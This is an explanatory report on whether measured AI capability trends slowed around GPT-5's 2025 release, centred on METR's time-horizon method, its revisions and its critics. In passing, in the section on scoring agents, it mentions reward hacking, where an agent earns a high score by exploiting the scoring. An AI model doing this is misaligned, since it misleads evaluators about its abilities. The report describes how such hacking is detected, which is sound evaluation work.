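# What measured AI capability trends showed during the 2025 debate over an AI slowdown

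## What was in dispute in 2025, and what would have counted as a slowdown?

In the summer of 2025, researchers, investors and journalists argued over whether progress in artificial intelligence had slowed, mainly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The argument intensified on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, more than two years after GPT-4. *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that people were watching the release to see whether the technology was advancing rapidly or hitting a plateau. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence".

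Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote that "we have reached a point of diminishing returns". Transformer's newsletter issue *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quoted the remark the day after GPT-5's launch. A day later, Marcus's essay *GPT-5* (2025) called the model "just the latest incremental advance". Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, called it "somewhat above-trend". The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in an essay that month also titled *GPT-5*, thought the model should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations.

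Some of the critics' claims had little to do with speed. Marcus mainly argues that making language models bigger will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most work. By "hitting a wall" he means "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". A rising test score doesn't contradict that. Measurements can most directly test the narrower claim that the best available models were improving more slowly than before.

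### How the models were improving

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport gave a technical reason to expect a slowdown. Up to GPT-4, companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Newport argued that further scaling brought smaller and smaller gains after GPT-4, so from about autumn 2024 companies turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. He expected this to produce better products, but not the leaps in ability seen earlier.

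Much of the post-training went into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) explains that these models keep their "thinking" tokens (words or pieces of words) separate from their answers, and that developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for correct final answers, which made R1 more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that tended to produce them.

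These models use inference compute, the computation a model performs while answering rather than during training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes several ways to use it. A model can extend one line of thought, produce many complete answers and have a vote or a checker pick one, or search among partial solutions. A score means little unless the tester states which method the model used and how much computation it took. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which smaller models with well-allocated inference compute beat larger ones on hard reasoning problems, though such gains depend on the task and the method.

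People who read GPT-5's launch scores and people who tried it in ChatGPT were not necessarily judging the same model. OpenAI ran its launch tests at "high" reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. In ChatGPT, a router sent each question to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model, so an easy-looking question could go to the quick one.

Michael Rovatsos speculated in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* (2025) that the reasoning model might just query existing models repeatedly until they did better. But in OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3, the company's previous reasoning model, while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens, so longer thinking can't explain the gain.

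Newport could be right about pre-training and still wrong about a slowdown. Wildeford listed four ways to improve a model: more pre-training, more reinforcement learning, more inference compute, and better scaffolding, meaning tools such as web search. If pre-training fades while the others take over, overall progress can continue at the same pace or even speed up. GPT-5 was also a poor test of Newport's premise. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the previous model, and that GPT-5 had not. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), took OpenAI's choice not to scale up pre-training that much as some evidence that the company expected weak returns from it. That supports Newport's premise, but whether capabilities improved more slowly has to be measured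 separately.

### Benchmarks, the frontier and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually the share completed. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real software problems. OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the 477 problems the company ran. With that many problems, the margin of error from chance is about four percentage points either way, so a model that scores one or two points higher or lower is roughly tied with GPT-5.

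The frontier on a benchmark is the best score any released model has reached by a given date, so it can't fall. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, GPT-5 scored below Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before. GPT-5 therefore left the frontier on that benchmark unchanged. A weak release from one company slows the frontier only if no other company raises it.

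A benchmark's maximum score also limits how much later models can gain. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025), pointed out that no later model could have repeated GPT-4's 67-point gain because only 33 points remained. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the failure rate fell by a factor of five, from 33% to 6.6%.

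A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it can no longer show further progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies the term when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. This distinction matters to the 2025 dispute because a test on which five leading models all score around 95% has little room left to measure progress. A real plateau would look more like five models scoring around 30% and still scoring that a year later, although a noisy or faulty test could produce the same pattern.

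Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, a count they made after the 2025 debate. The exact share depends on how their index adjusts for test size. The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise, and it treats a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20 (the square root) so that very large tests don't dominate. When they removed this adjustment, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same category of saturation, though the ranking of benchmarks barely changed. Still, nobody disputes that single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale for this reason.

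### Why the choice of scale matters

Suppose that the longest task the best AI model can handle starts at one minute and doubles every six months. Suppose also that a test has 100 tasks of various lengths, and that each model solves every task up to its maximum length and none that are longer. All the numbers here are invented.

| Month | Longest task (minutes) | Doublings since the start | Score on the test |
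|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 18 | 8 | 3 | 55% |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 85% |
| 30 | 32 | 5 | 95% |
| 36 | 64 | 6 | 100% |

On an ordinary graph, the minutes stay near the bottom and then rise steeply. The last step adds 32 minutes, more than all the earlier steps together, and the same would have been true of the latest step at any point in the series. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiplication, so going from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as going from 32 to 64, and the points lie on a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a downward bend means the doublings are taking longer.

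In the last column, by contrast, progress seems to speed up sharply in the second year and stall in the third, although the models improved at a constant pace throughout. This pattern appears only because the test's author happened to write 65 of the 100 tasks with lengths between four and sixteen minutes.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob argues that most real benchmarks have this defect. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had 300 of them, so a jump of 20 points means 60 more solved. That could reflect a broad gain in mathematical skill, or one new trick that solved 60 similar problems. Vaintrob would use such scores to rank models loosely and record milestones, but not to identify speed-ups or slowdowns. She has more trust in measures whose units mean something outside the test, such as the minutes in METR's time horizon. The time horizon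 is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that an AI agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Still, a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as capable, so a straight line on a logarithmic graph shows steady growth in task length but not how much "intelligence" each doubling represents.

### Trend, generation and expectation

Much of the disagreement in August 2025 came from people comparing GPT-5 with different things.

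One way to test for a slowdown is to extend the trend line through earlier frontier models to a new model's release date and see whether the new model lands near it. Barnes used this test. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at two hours and seventeen minutes, a record at the time.

Marcus compared generations. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each struck people as a radical advance on the model before, and GPT-5 did not. But the size of a step between generations depends on how long the company waited. In the invented series, a generation that arrives after 36 months brings a 64-fold gain and one that arrives after 24 months brings a 16-fold gain, though the pace never changes. (On the real time horizon, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put GPT-5 at 25 times GPT-4, against 36 times for GPT-4 over GPT-3, and found both consistent with the longer trend.) The size of the step also depends on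 what was released in between. Wildeford thought that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, would have better deserved the name GPT-5. Lovely complained that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, while they remembered GPT-4 beside much older technology. Marcus also wrote that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which is a fair point about OpenAI's lead over its competitors. It is weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving, because Grok 4 was itself part of the recent progress.

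The last way to judge a slowdown is against what people expected, and OpenAI had set those expectations itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the model to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Marcus thought people might have accepted an incremental update if Altman had not kept hinting at much more.

A single release can meet one of these standards and miss another. Greenblatt, for example, judged that progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate on programming tasks but slower than he had expected, and he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be automated very early.

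### Deceleration, continuation and acceleration

Deceleration means that the rate of improvement fell, continuation that it stayed the same, and acceleration that it rose, each measured on a stated scale against a stated earlier period. The natural rate is doublings per year for the time horizon and points per year for an index that combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark scored as a percentage gives weaker evidence, for the reasons above, though it can show that the best models have not improved.

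The choice of scale and the choice of earlier period can each change the verdict. If the invented series had gone from 64 minutes to 100 and then to 150, each step would have added more minutes than the one before, so growth measured in minutes would have accelerated. On a logarithmic scale it would have decelerated, because the growth factor would have dropped from 2 to about 1.5. Similarly, if a horizon doubled every eight months up to 2023, every four months in 2024 and every six months in 2025, the 2025 pace would be an acceleration compared with the pace up to 2023 but a deceleration compared with 2024. Progress would not have stalled in either example, since a stall would require a rate close to zero.

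A few months of data can rarely show whether AI progress has sped up, slowed down or stalled. METR's range for GPT-5's time horizon ran from about one hour to four and a half hours, roughly a factor of two on either side of the central estimate. If the true horizon doubles every six months and each estimate has an independent error of that size, two models released six months apart could show anything from a slight fall to a fivefold rise. Over three years, the same errors would put the measured doubling time between five and eight months. Real comparisons are a little more precise, because models tested on the same tasks share some of the error.

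Companies also choose when to release models and what to aim for in each release. Altman said that the main goals for GPT-5 were real-world usefulness and affordability. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* (2025), observed that frequent releases make each step smaller, so progress feels slower even when the total improvement is the same.

A one-time jump in capability can also look like a change in the rate of progress. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) stated that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". Greenblatt saw a similar speed-up in the time-horizon figures, but noted that they also fitted a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by progress closer to the old pace. In August 2025, too few models had followed o3 to distinguish between the two explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*,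 an analysis made after the debate, uses a sounder test. It fits several candidate curves to the record, some with a constant rate and some without, and checks which best predicts data not used to fit them.

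## How is an AI agent's time horizon measured, and what trend had it shown?

Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon to address this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their tasks take a skilled person from a second to more than a day, so one scale can cover both weak and strong models. METR published the paper in March 2025, so its trend line was available during the debate over GPT-5 that August.

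### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR's original suite, TH1, has 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions", because it needed tasks easy enough to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds.

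One atomic action is to choose which of four files most likely contains a password (one is named "credentials.txt"). A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, if possible by a factor of 30.

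METR's staff wrote the atomic actions before seeing how any AI did on them, and HCAST aimed for realistic work rather than the hardest problems available. These choices matter for measuring a trend because if a benchmark includes only questions that current models get wrong, those models all start near zero and the first improvements look enormous.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience. For HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75.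 METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

In RE-Bench, everyone gets eight hours to score as high as possible, so all seven tasks count as eight hours long. For the atomic actions, METR's own employees used a web app that timed only reading the question and choosing an answer, because METR's usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead, which is too much when a task takes two seconds.

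The experts succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR left the failures out of the timings, partly because many people seemed to have given up for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. The pay scheme rewarded them for abandoning a task for one where they expected to earn more. But the people who finish a hard task are often those who found it easy, so METR suspects it has underestimated the length of its longest tasks, and perhaps the pace of AI progress.

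### Running and scoring the agents

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. In METR's simplest scaffold, the model writes one command at a time, usually Python code or an instruction to the operating system. It reads the output and continues until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. For o1, METR used a more elaborate scaffold in which the model proposes six commands and rates them, and the scaffold runs the highest-rated one. METR develops its scaffolds on a separate set of tasks to avoid tuning them to the test.

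For the March paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. When a task produces a graded score, METR sets a threshold for success based on human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target the human experts were also trying to reach, and on RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

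Staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of latest results, both software and people flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

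### From scores to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the logarithm of the task's length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. Tasks that closely resemble each other get less weight, so that a large group of them can't dominate the result.

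With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Take an invented agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1:

| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, or 15 minutes for this agent. With a β of 2, success would fall more sharply around the 50% point, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. These invented numbers are close to real ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. So an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks is fairly dependable only on tasks about a quarter as long.

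Psychologists score exams with a similar formula, but they usually infer how hard each question is from who gets it right. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts. The ranges for single models are wide because two tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. But if the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon rises and the slope of the trend hardly changes, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

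### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert needs for the task, not how long an agent can run by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, and an agent could run all night and achieve nothing. The misreading is persistent enough that a METR (2026) note on the method's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors, corrects it again and describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour.

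Task length measures serial work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault reveals the next.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so it doesn't show whether an agent has an even chance on each task or always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR checked this for GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Retrying after a failure therefore helps with some tasks, but the agent seems unable to do many others however often it tries.

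The human in the comparison is new to the project. METR's tasks come with all the necessary instructions, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### The trend up to March 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and the points fell close to a straight line. In the March version, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval (the range that the data leave plausible) of 171 to 249 days. The fit had an R² of at least 0.96, which means that release date accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Some of the points were:

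| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | November 2023 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |

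The first and last rows alone give nearly the same result. The time horizon grew from 2 seconds to 59 minutes in six years, which is almost eleven doublings, or one every six to seven months.

Estimates of the doubling time vary more over shorter periods. The doubling time to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about five and a half months when measured from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but three and a half months when measured from GPT-4o, which came out six months later and was hardly better. The paper raised the possibility that the trend had sped up since 2024, but with little confidence, because the evidence came from only a handful of models. A later version of the paper, which came out after the 2025 debate, gives a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models.

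A straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date, both fitted the data badly. The data could not rule out an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth. The exponential curve's good fit is therefore evidence that progress had not slowed by March 2025, but much weaker evidence about what would happen next.

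Changing the required success rate made almost no difference to the trend. In the later version, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the two double at nearly the same rate, every 204 days for 80% horizons and every 207 days for 50% horizons.

On SWE-bench Verified, time horizons also grew exponentially but much faster, doubling about every 70 days. That rate is probably exaggerated, because annotators estimated how long the benchmark's problems take humans. When METR had people do four of the problems labeled as taking less than 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy problems take longer than their labels, the calculation understates the weaker models' horizons and so overstates the growth from weaker to stronger models.

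Much of the newer models' gain in time horizon seems to have come from recovering better after mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. In a sample of failed attempts, GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that hadn't worked in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two samples don't match exactly, because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

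### New models before GPT-5

OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4 followed between April and July 2025. In an April comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR researcher put o3's horizon at about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from the earlier 59 minutes because METR had retested the model on an updated set of tasks. The researcher also said that o3 was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin. A forum thread, *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 92 minutes for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4, with an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes for both. Grok 4's measured horizon was roughly 110 minutes.

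The table compares these figures with two projections from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes to each model's release date, one assuming a doubling every seven months and the other every four months.

| Model | Released | Measured | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 min | 64 min | 72 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 80 min | 72 min | 89 min |
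| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 110 min | 84 min | 116 min |

All three models beat the seven-month pace, and o3 also beat the four-month pace. On a logarithmic scale, this looks like an acceleration, or at least a continuation, of the trend since 2019. METR interpreted the recent data the same way in its progress report that summer.

The step from o3 to Grok 4, which a sceptic could have cited as evidence of a slowdown, is too small to support a conclusion. The frontier rose by only about 20% in twelve weeks, which corresponds to a doubling time of nearly eleven months, but these models' ranges were probably about as wide as GPT-5's. The later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper also puts o3 at around 110 minutes, a revision as large as the entire gap between o3 and Grok 4.

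Different token budgets also complicate the comparison between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR let o3 use up to 16 million tokens on an HCAST task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. When a reader asked whether the larger budget explained the improvement, a METR employee replied that the group had originally chosen 2 million because agents tended to stop improving well before reaching it. The employee mostly expected a higher limit to make no meaningful difference, but conceded that the 2 million limit might be out of date.

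The researcher who reported o3's result expected the fast pace to last only on well-defined tasks that a program can score, because companies can apply reinforcement learning to them most easily. Nearly all the tasks in METR's suite are of this kind. The researcher guessed that horizons on such tasks would double every three to four months, while horizons on more realistic work would keep doubling every seven months. If that guess was right, METR's results showed an acceleration that people using the models in their jobs would have noticed much less.

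The same comment included a forecast that, at the previous year's pace of one doubling every three and a half months, frontier models would reach a time horizon of 16 hours in about a year, and HCAST would no longer be able to measure it. In May 2026, thirteen months later, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

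### Other kinds of task

In July 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out, METR published a study that applied the method to domains outside its own suite: mathematics contests, scientific questions, computer use, questions about videos, self-driving cars and simulated robots. The benchmarks included AIME, an American school mathematics competition; GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions; and OSWorld, in which an agent operates ordinary desktop software. For driving, METR used data on Tesla's self-driving system.

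These benchmarks were not built to measure time horizons, so METR had to estimate the human times from whatever their makers had recorded. Where results for individual questions existed, it could fit the same kind of curve as before. In an early version of the analysis, it adjusted for questions that many people get wrong by dividing the average human time by the share of people who succeeded. A question that takes ten minutes on average and that half of people get wrong would count as 20 minutes long.

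Horizons also grew exponentially in the other domains, with a median doubling time of about four months, but the rates varied widely. In preliminary figures, the horizon on mathematics contests had grown about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months. Tesla's system had improved sixfold in three years, doubling about every fourteen months. The doubling time for METR's software tasks fell between these two.

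So the faster recent pace also appeared on tasks other than METR's own. The study provides less evidence about ordinary office work, because most of its benchmarks consist of questions with a single correct answer. OSWorld is the benchmark closest to such work, and its horizon was about a hundred times shorter than those in most of the other domains. Models may have been bad at long series of actions, or they may just have had trouble seeing the screen and controlling the mouse. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a two-hour horizon for software can't be assumed to apply to other jobs.

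In a few cases, the method barely applied because it depends on longer tasks being harder. On Video-MME, which tests models with questions about videos, models did about as well on long videos as on short ones. Video length is also a poor measure of human effort, since a person who skips to the relevant scene may be able to answer a question about an hour-long video in five or ten minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, the time a job took people did little to predict whether a model could do it.

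## How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

METR's time horizons contain large errors, and both METR and its critics have found more of them since the 2025 debate. But a claim that progress slowed down or sped up depends on the slope of the trend, and many errors don't touch the slope. If METR's method doubled every model's horizon, every point on the logarithmic graph would move up by the same distance and the doubling time would stay the same. To change the slope, an error has to grow or shrink as models improve. In symbols, if

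measured horizon = c × (true horizon)^k

then c shifts only the level, while k divides the doubling time. With a k of 1.25, a true doubling time of seven months would look like 5.6 months.

An error in measuring one model also distorts a short trend more than a long one. Suppose horizons double every six months, but an error makes the newest model's horizon look twice as long as it is. METR would report a doubling time of five and a half months over six years, but four months over the last year alone. The debate in August 2025 was about the recent trend.

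### Errors in the level, and wide ranges

In METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, estimates that different conventions for measuring how long tasks take people could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average of the experts' times would lengthen the measured task times by about 25%, and hiring top engineers would shorten them. Such choices mostly shift all the models' horizons together.

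Kwa also argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Drawing a line from each of those values to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives doubling times of about 172 and 216 days, so a sixfold uncertainty in GPT-2's horizon changes the six-year doubling time by about a month and a half.

Random error is a bigger problem over short periods. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is three and a half hours or six and a half. Even though models tested on the same tasks share some of the error, he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark),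 METR* notes that the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable.

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so the close match between their doubling times only weakly confirms the trend.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, that had passed its quality checks since the original paper. It removed 15 tasks and altered 53 others, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long people take, and 13 both. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

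METR also moved its evaluations from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of this move from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Some horizons changed noticeably (o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164), but not in a consistent direction. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes. METR attributes most of the revision's effect to the change in tasks and to random noise.

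The effect on the doubling time depends on where the trend starts:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

None of these figures existed in August 2025, and even the TH1 column includes models released later that year. The change since 2023 is substantial, since horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year with a doubling time of 165 days and almost sevenfold with one of 131 days.

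The slope changed because the older models' horizons went down while the newer models' went up. The horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for GPT-4's March 2023 version and from 8.5 to 3.6 for its November 2023 version. It rose by 29% for o3, 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A model's horizon summarises its performance on one collection of tasks, and a different collection can favour stronger or weaker models.

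The estimated trend since 2019 stayed about the same partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since retesting them would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The revision left those points fixed, lowered the middle of the graph and raised the recent end. The best straight line therefore has about the same slope as before but fits slightly worse, which strengthened the case that progress sped up at some point.

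The new estimate of 131 days is just inside TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks came from TH1, landing inside it is less reassuring than it would be if every task were new. In both versions, horizons doubled faster after 2023 than over the whole period since 2019.

GPT-4's large fall may reflect only a small difference in success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for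 AI models, so a small difference in success rate produces a large difference in minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This could have distorted the slope, because the frontier crossed this range between 2023 and late 2024. But when Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published trend. Minutes are therefore a poor unit in part of the range, but the graph as a whole still tracks ability on these tasks quite well, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

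### Too few long tasks, and a fitting mistake

METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 and estimated the other 26. (In TH1, it had measured six of 14.) In his note, Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR has systematically over- or underestimated how long these tasks take humans, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Such an error would change the trend's slope because only the newest models succeed on enough long tasks for their lengths to matter much.

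In March 2026, METR estimated how noisy the task lengths are. Its analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the length estimates within a factor of four. This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task can rank among the longest just because its estimate is too high. That would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

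The simplest check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. METR also added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, from 12 hours to about seven and a half. The extrapolation is uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. But for models before Claude Opus 4.5, the same procedure made no substantial difference. Random noise in task lengths is therefore a reason to doubt the steepest part of the trend, in late 2025 and 2026, but much less reason to doubt the figures people had in August 2025. This test would not detect a consistent bias in METR's estimates, which is Cunningham's worry.

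The same analysis explains a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. When fitting each model's success curve, METR's code scored how well the curve matched the data, then subtracted a penalty proportional to β², the square of the curve's steepness. Statisticians often use such penalties to avoid fitting noise. Here the penalty made every curve too shallow, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks for strong models and to shorter tasks for weak ones.

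This error did affect the slope, exaggerating progress. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. But a 20% cut removes only about a third of a doubling. Horizons on TH1.1 doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction would lengthen the 131-day doubling time by about a week.

### Could the curve be an S-curve?

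*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) makes the most developed argument that AI progress follows an S-curve, or sigmoid. The paper fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

If that were right, the sceptics of summer 2025 would have been right too. By the inflection point of a sigmoid, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale has dropped to half its initial value, and the curve levels off at twice its height there. The frontier time horizon was between an hour and a half and two hours in June 2025, so horizons would have stopped growing at three to four hours.

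The sigmoid fits those 15 points well, with a typical error of about five minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But this comparison measures errors in minutes, so the result depends mainly on the last few models, which have the longest horizons. Putting GPT-2's horizon at three minutes instead of two seconds, a 90-fold error, would add less to the total than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's nearly three hours by four minutes. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so being off by a given factor counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

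Their more interesting argument concerns the mechanism. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve:

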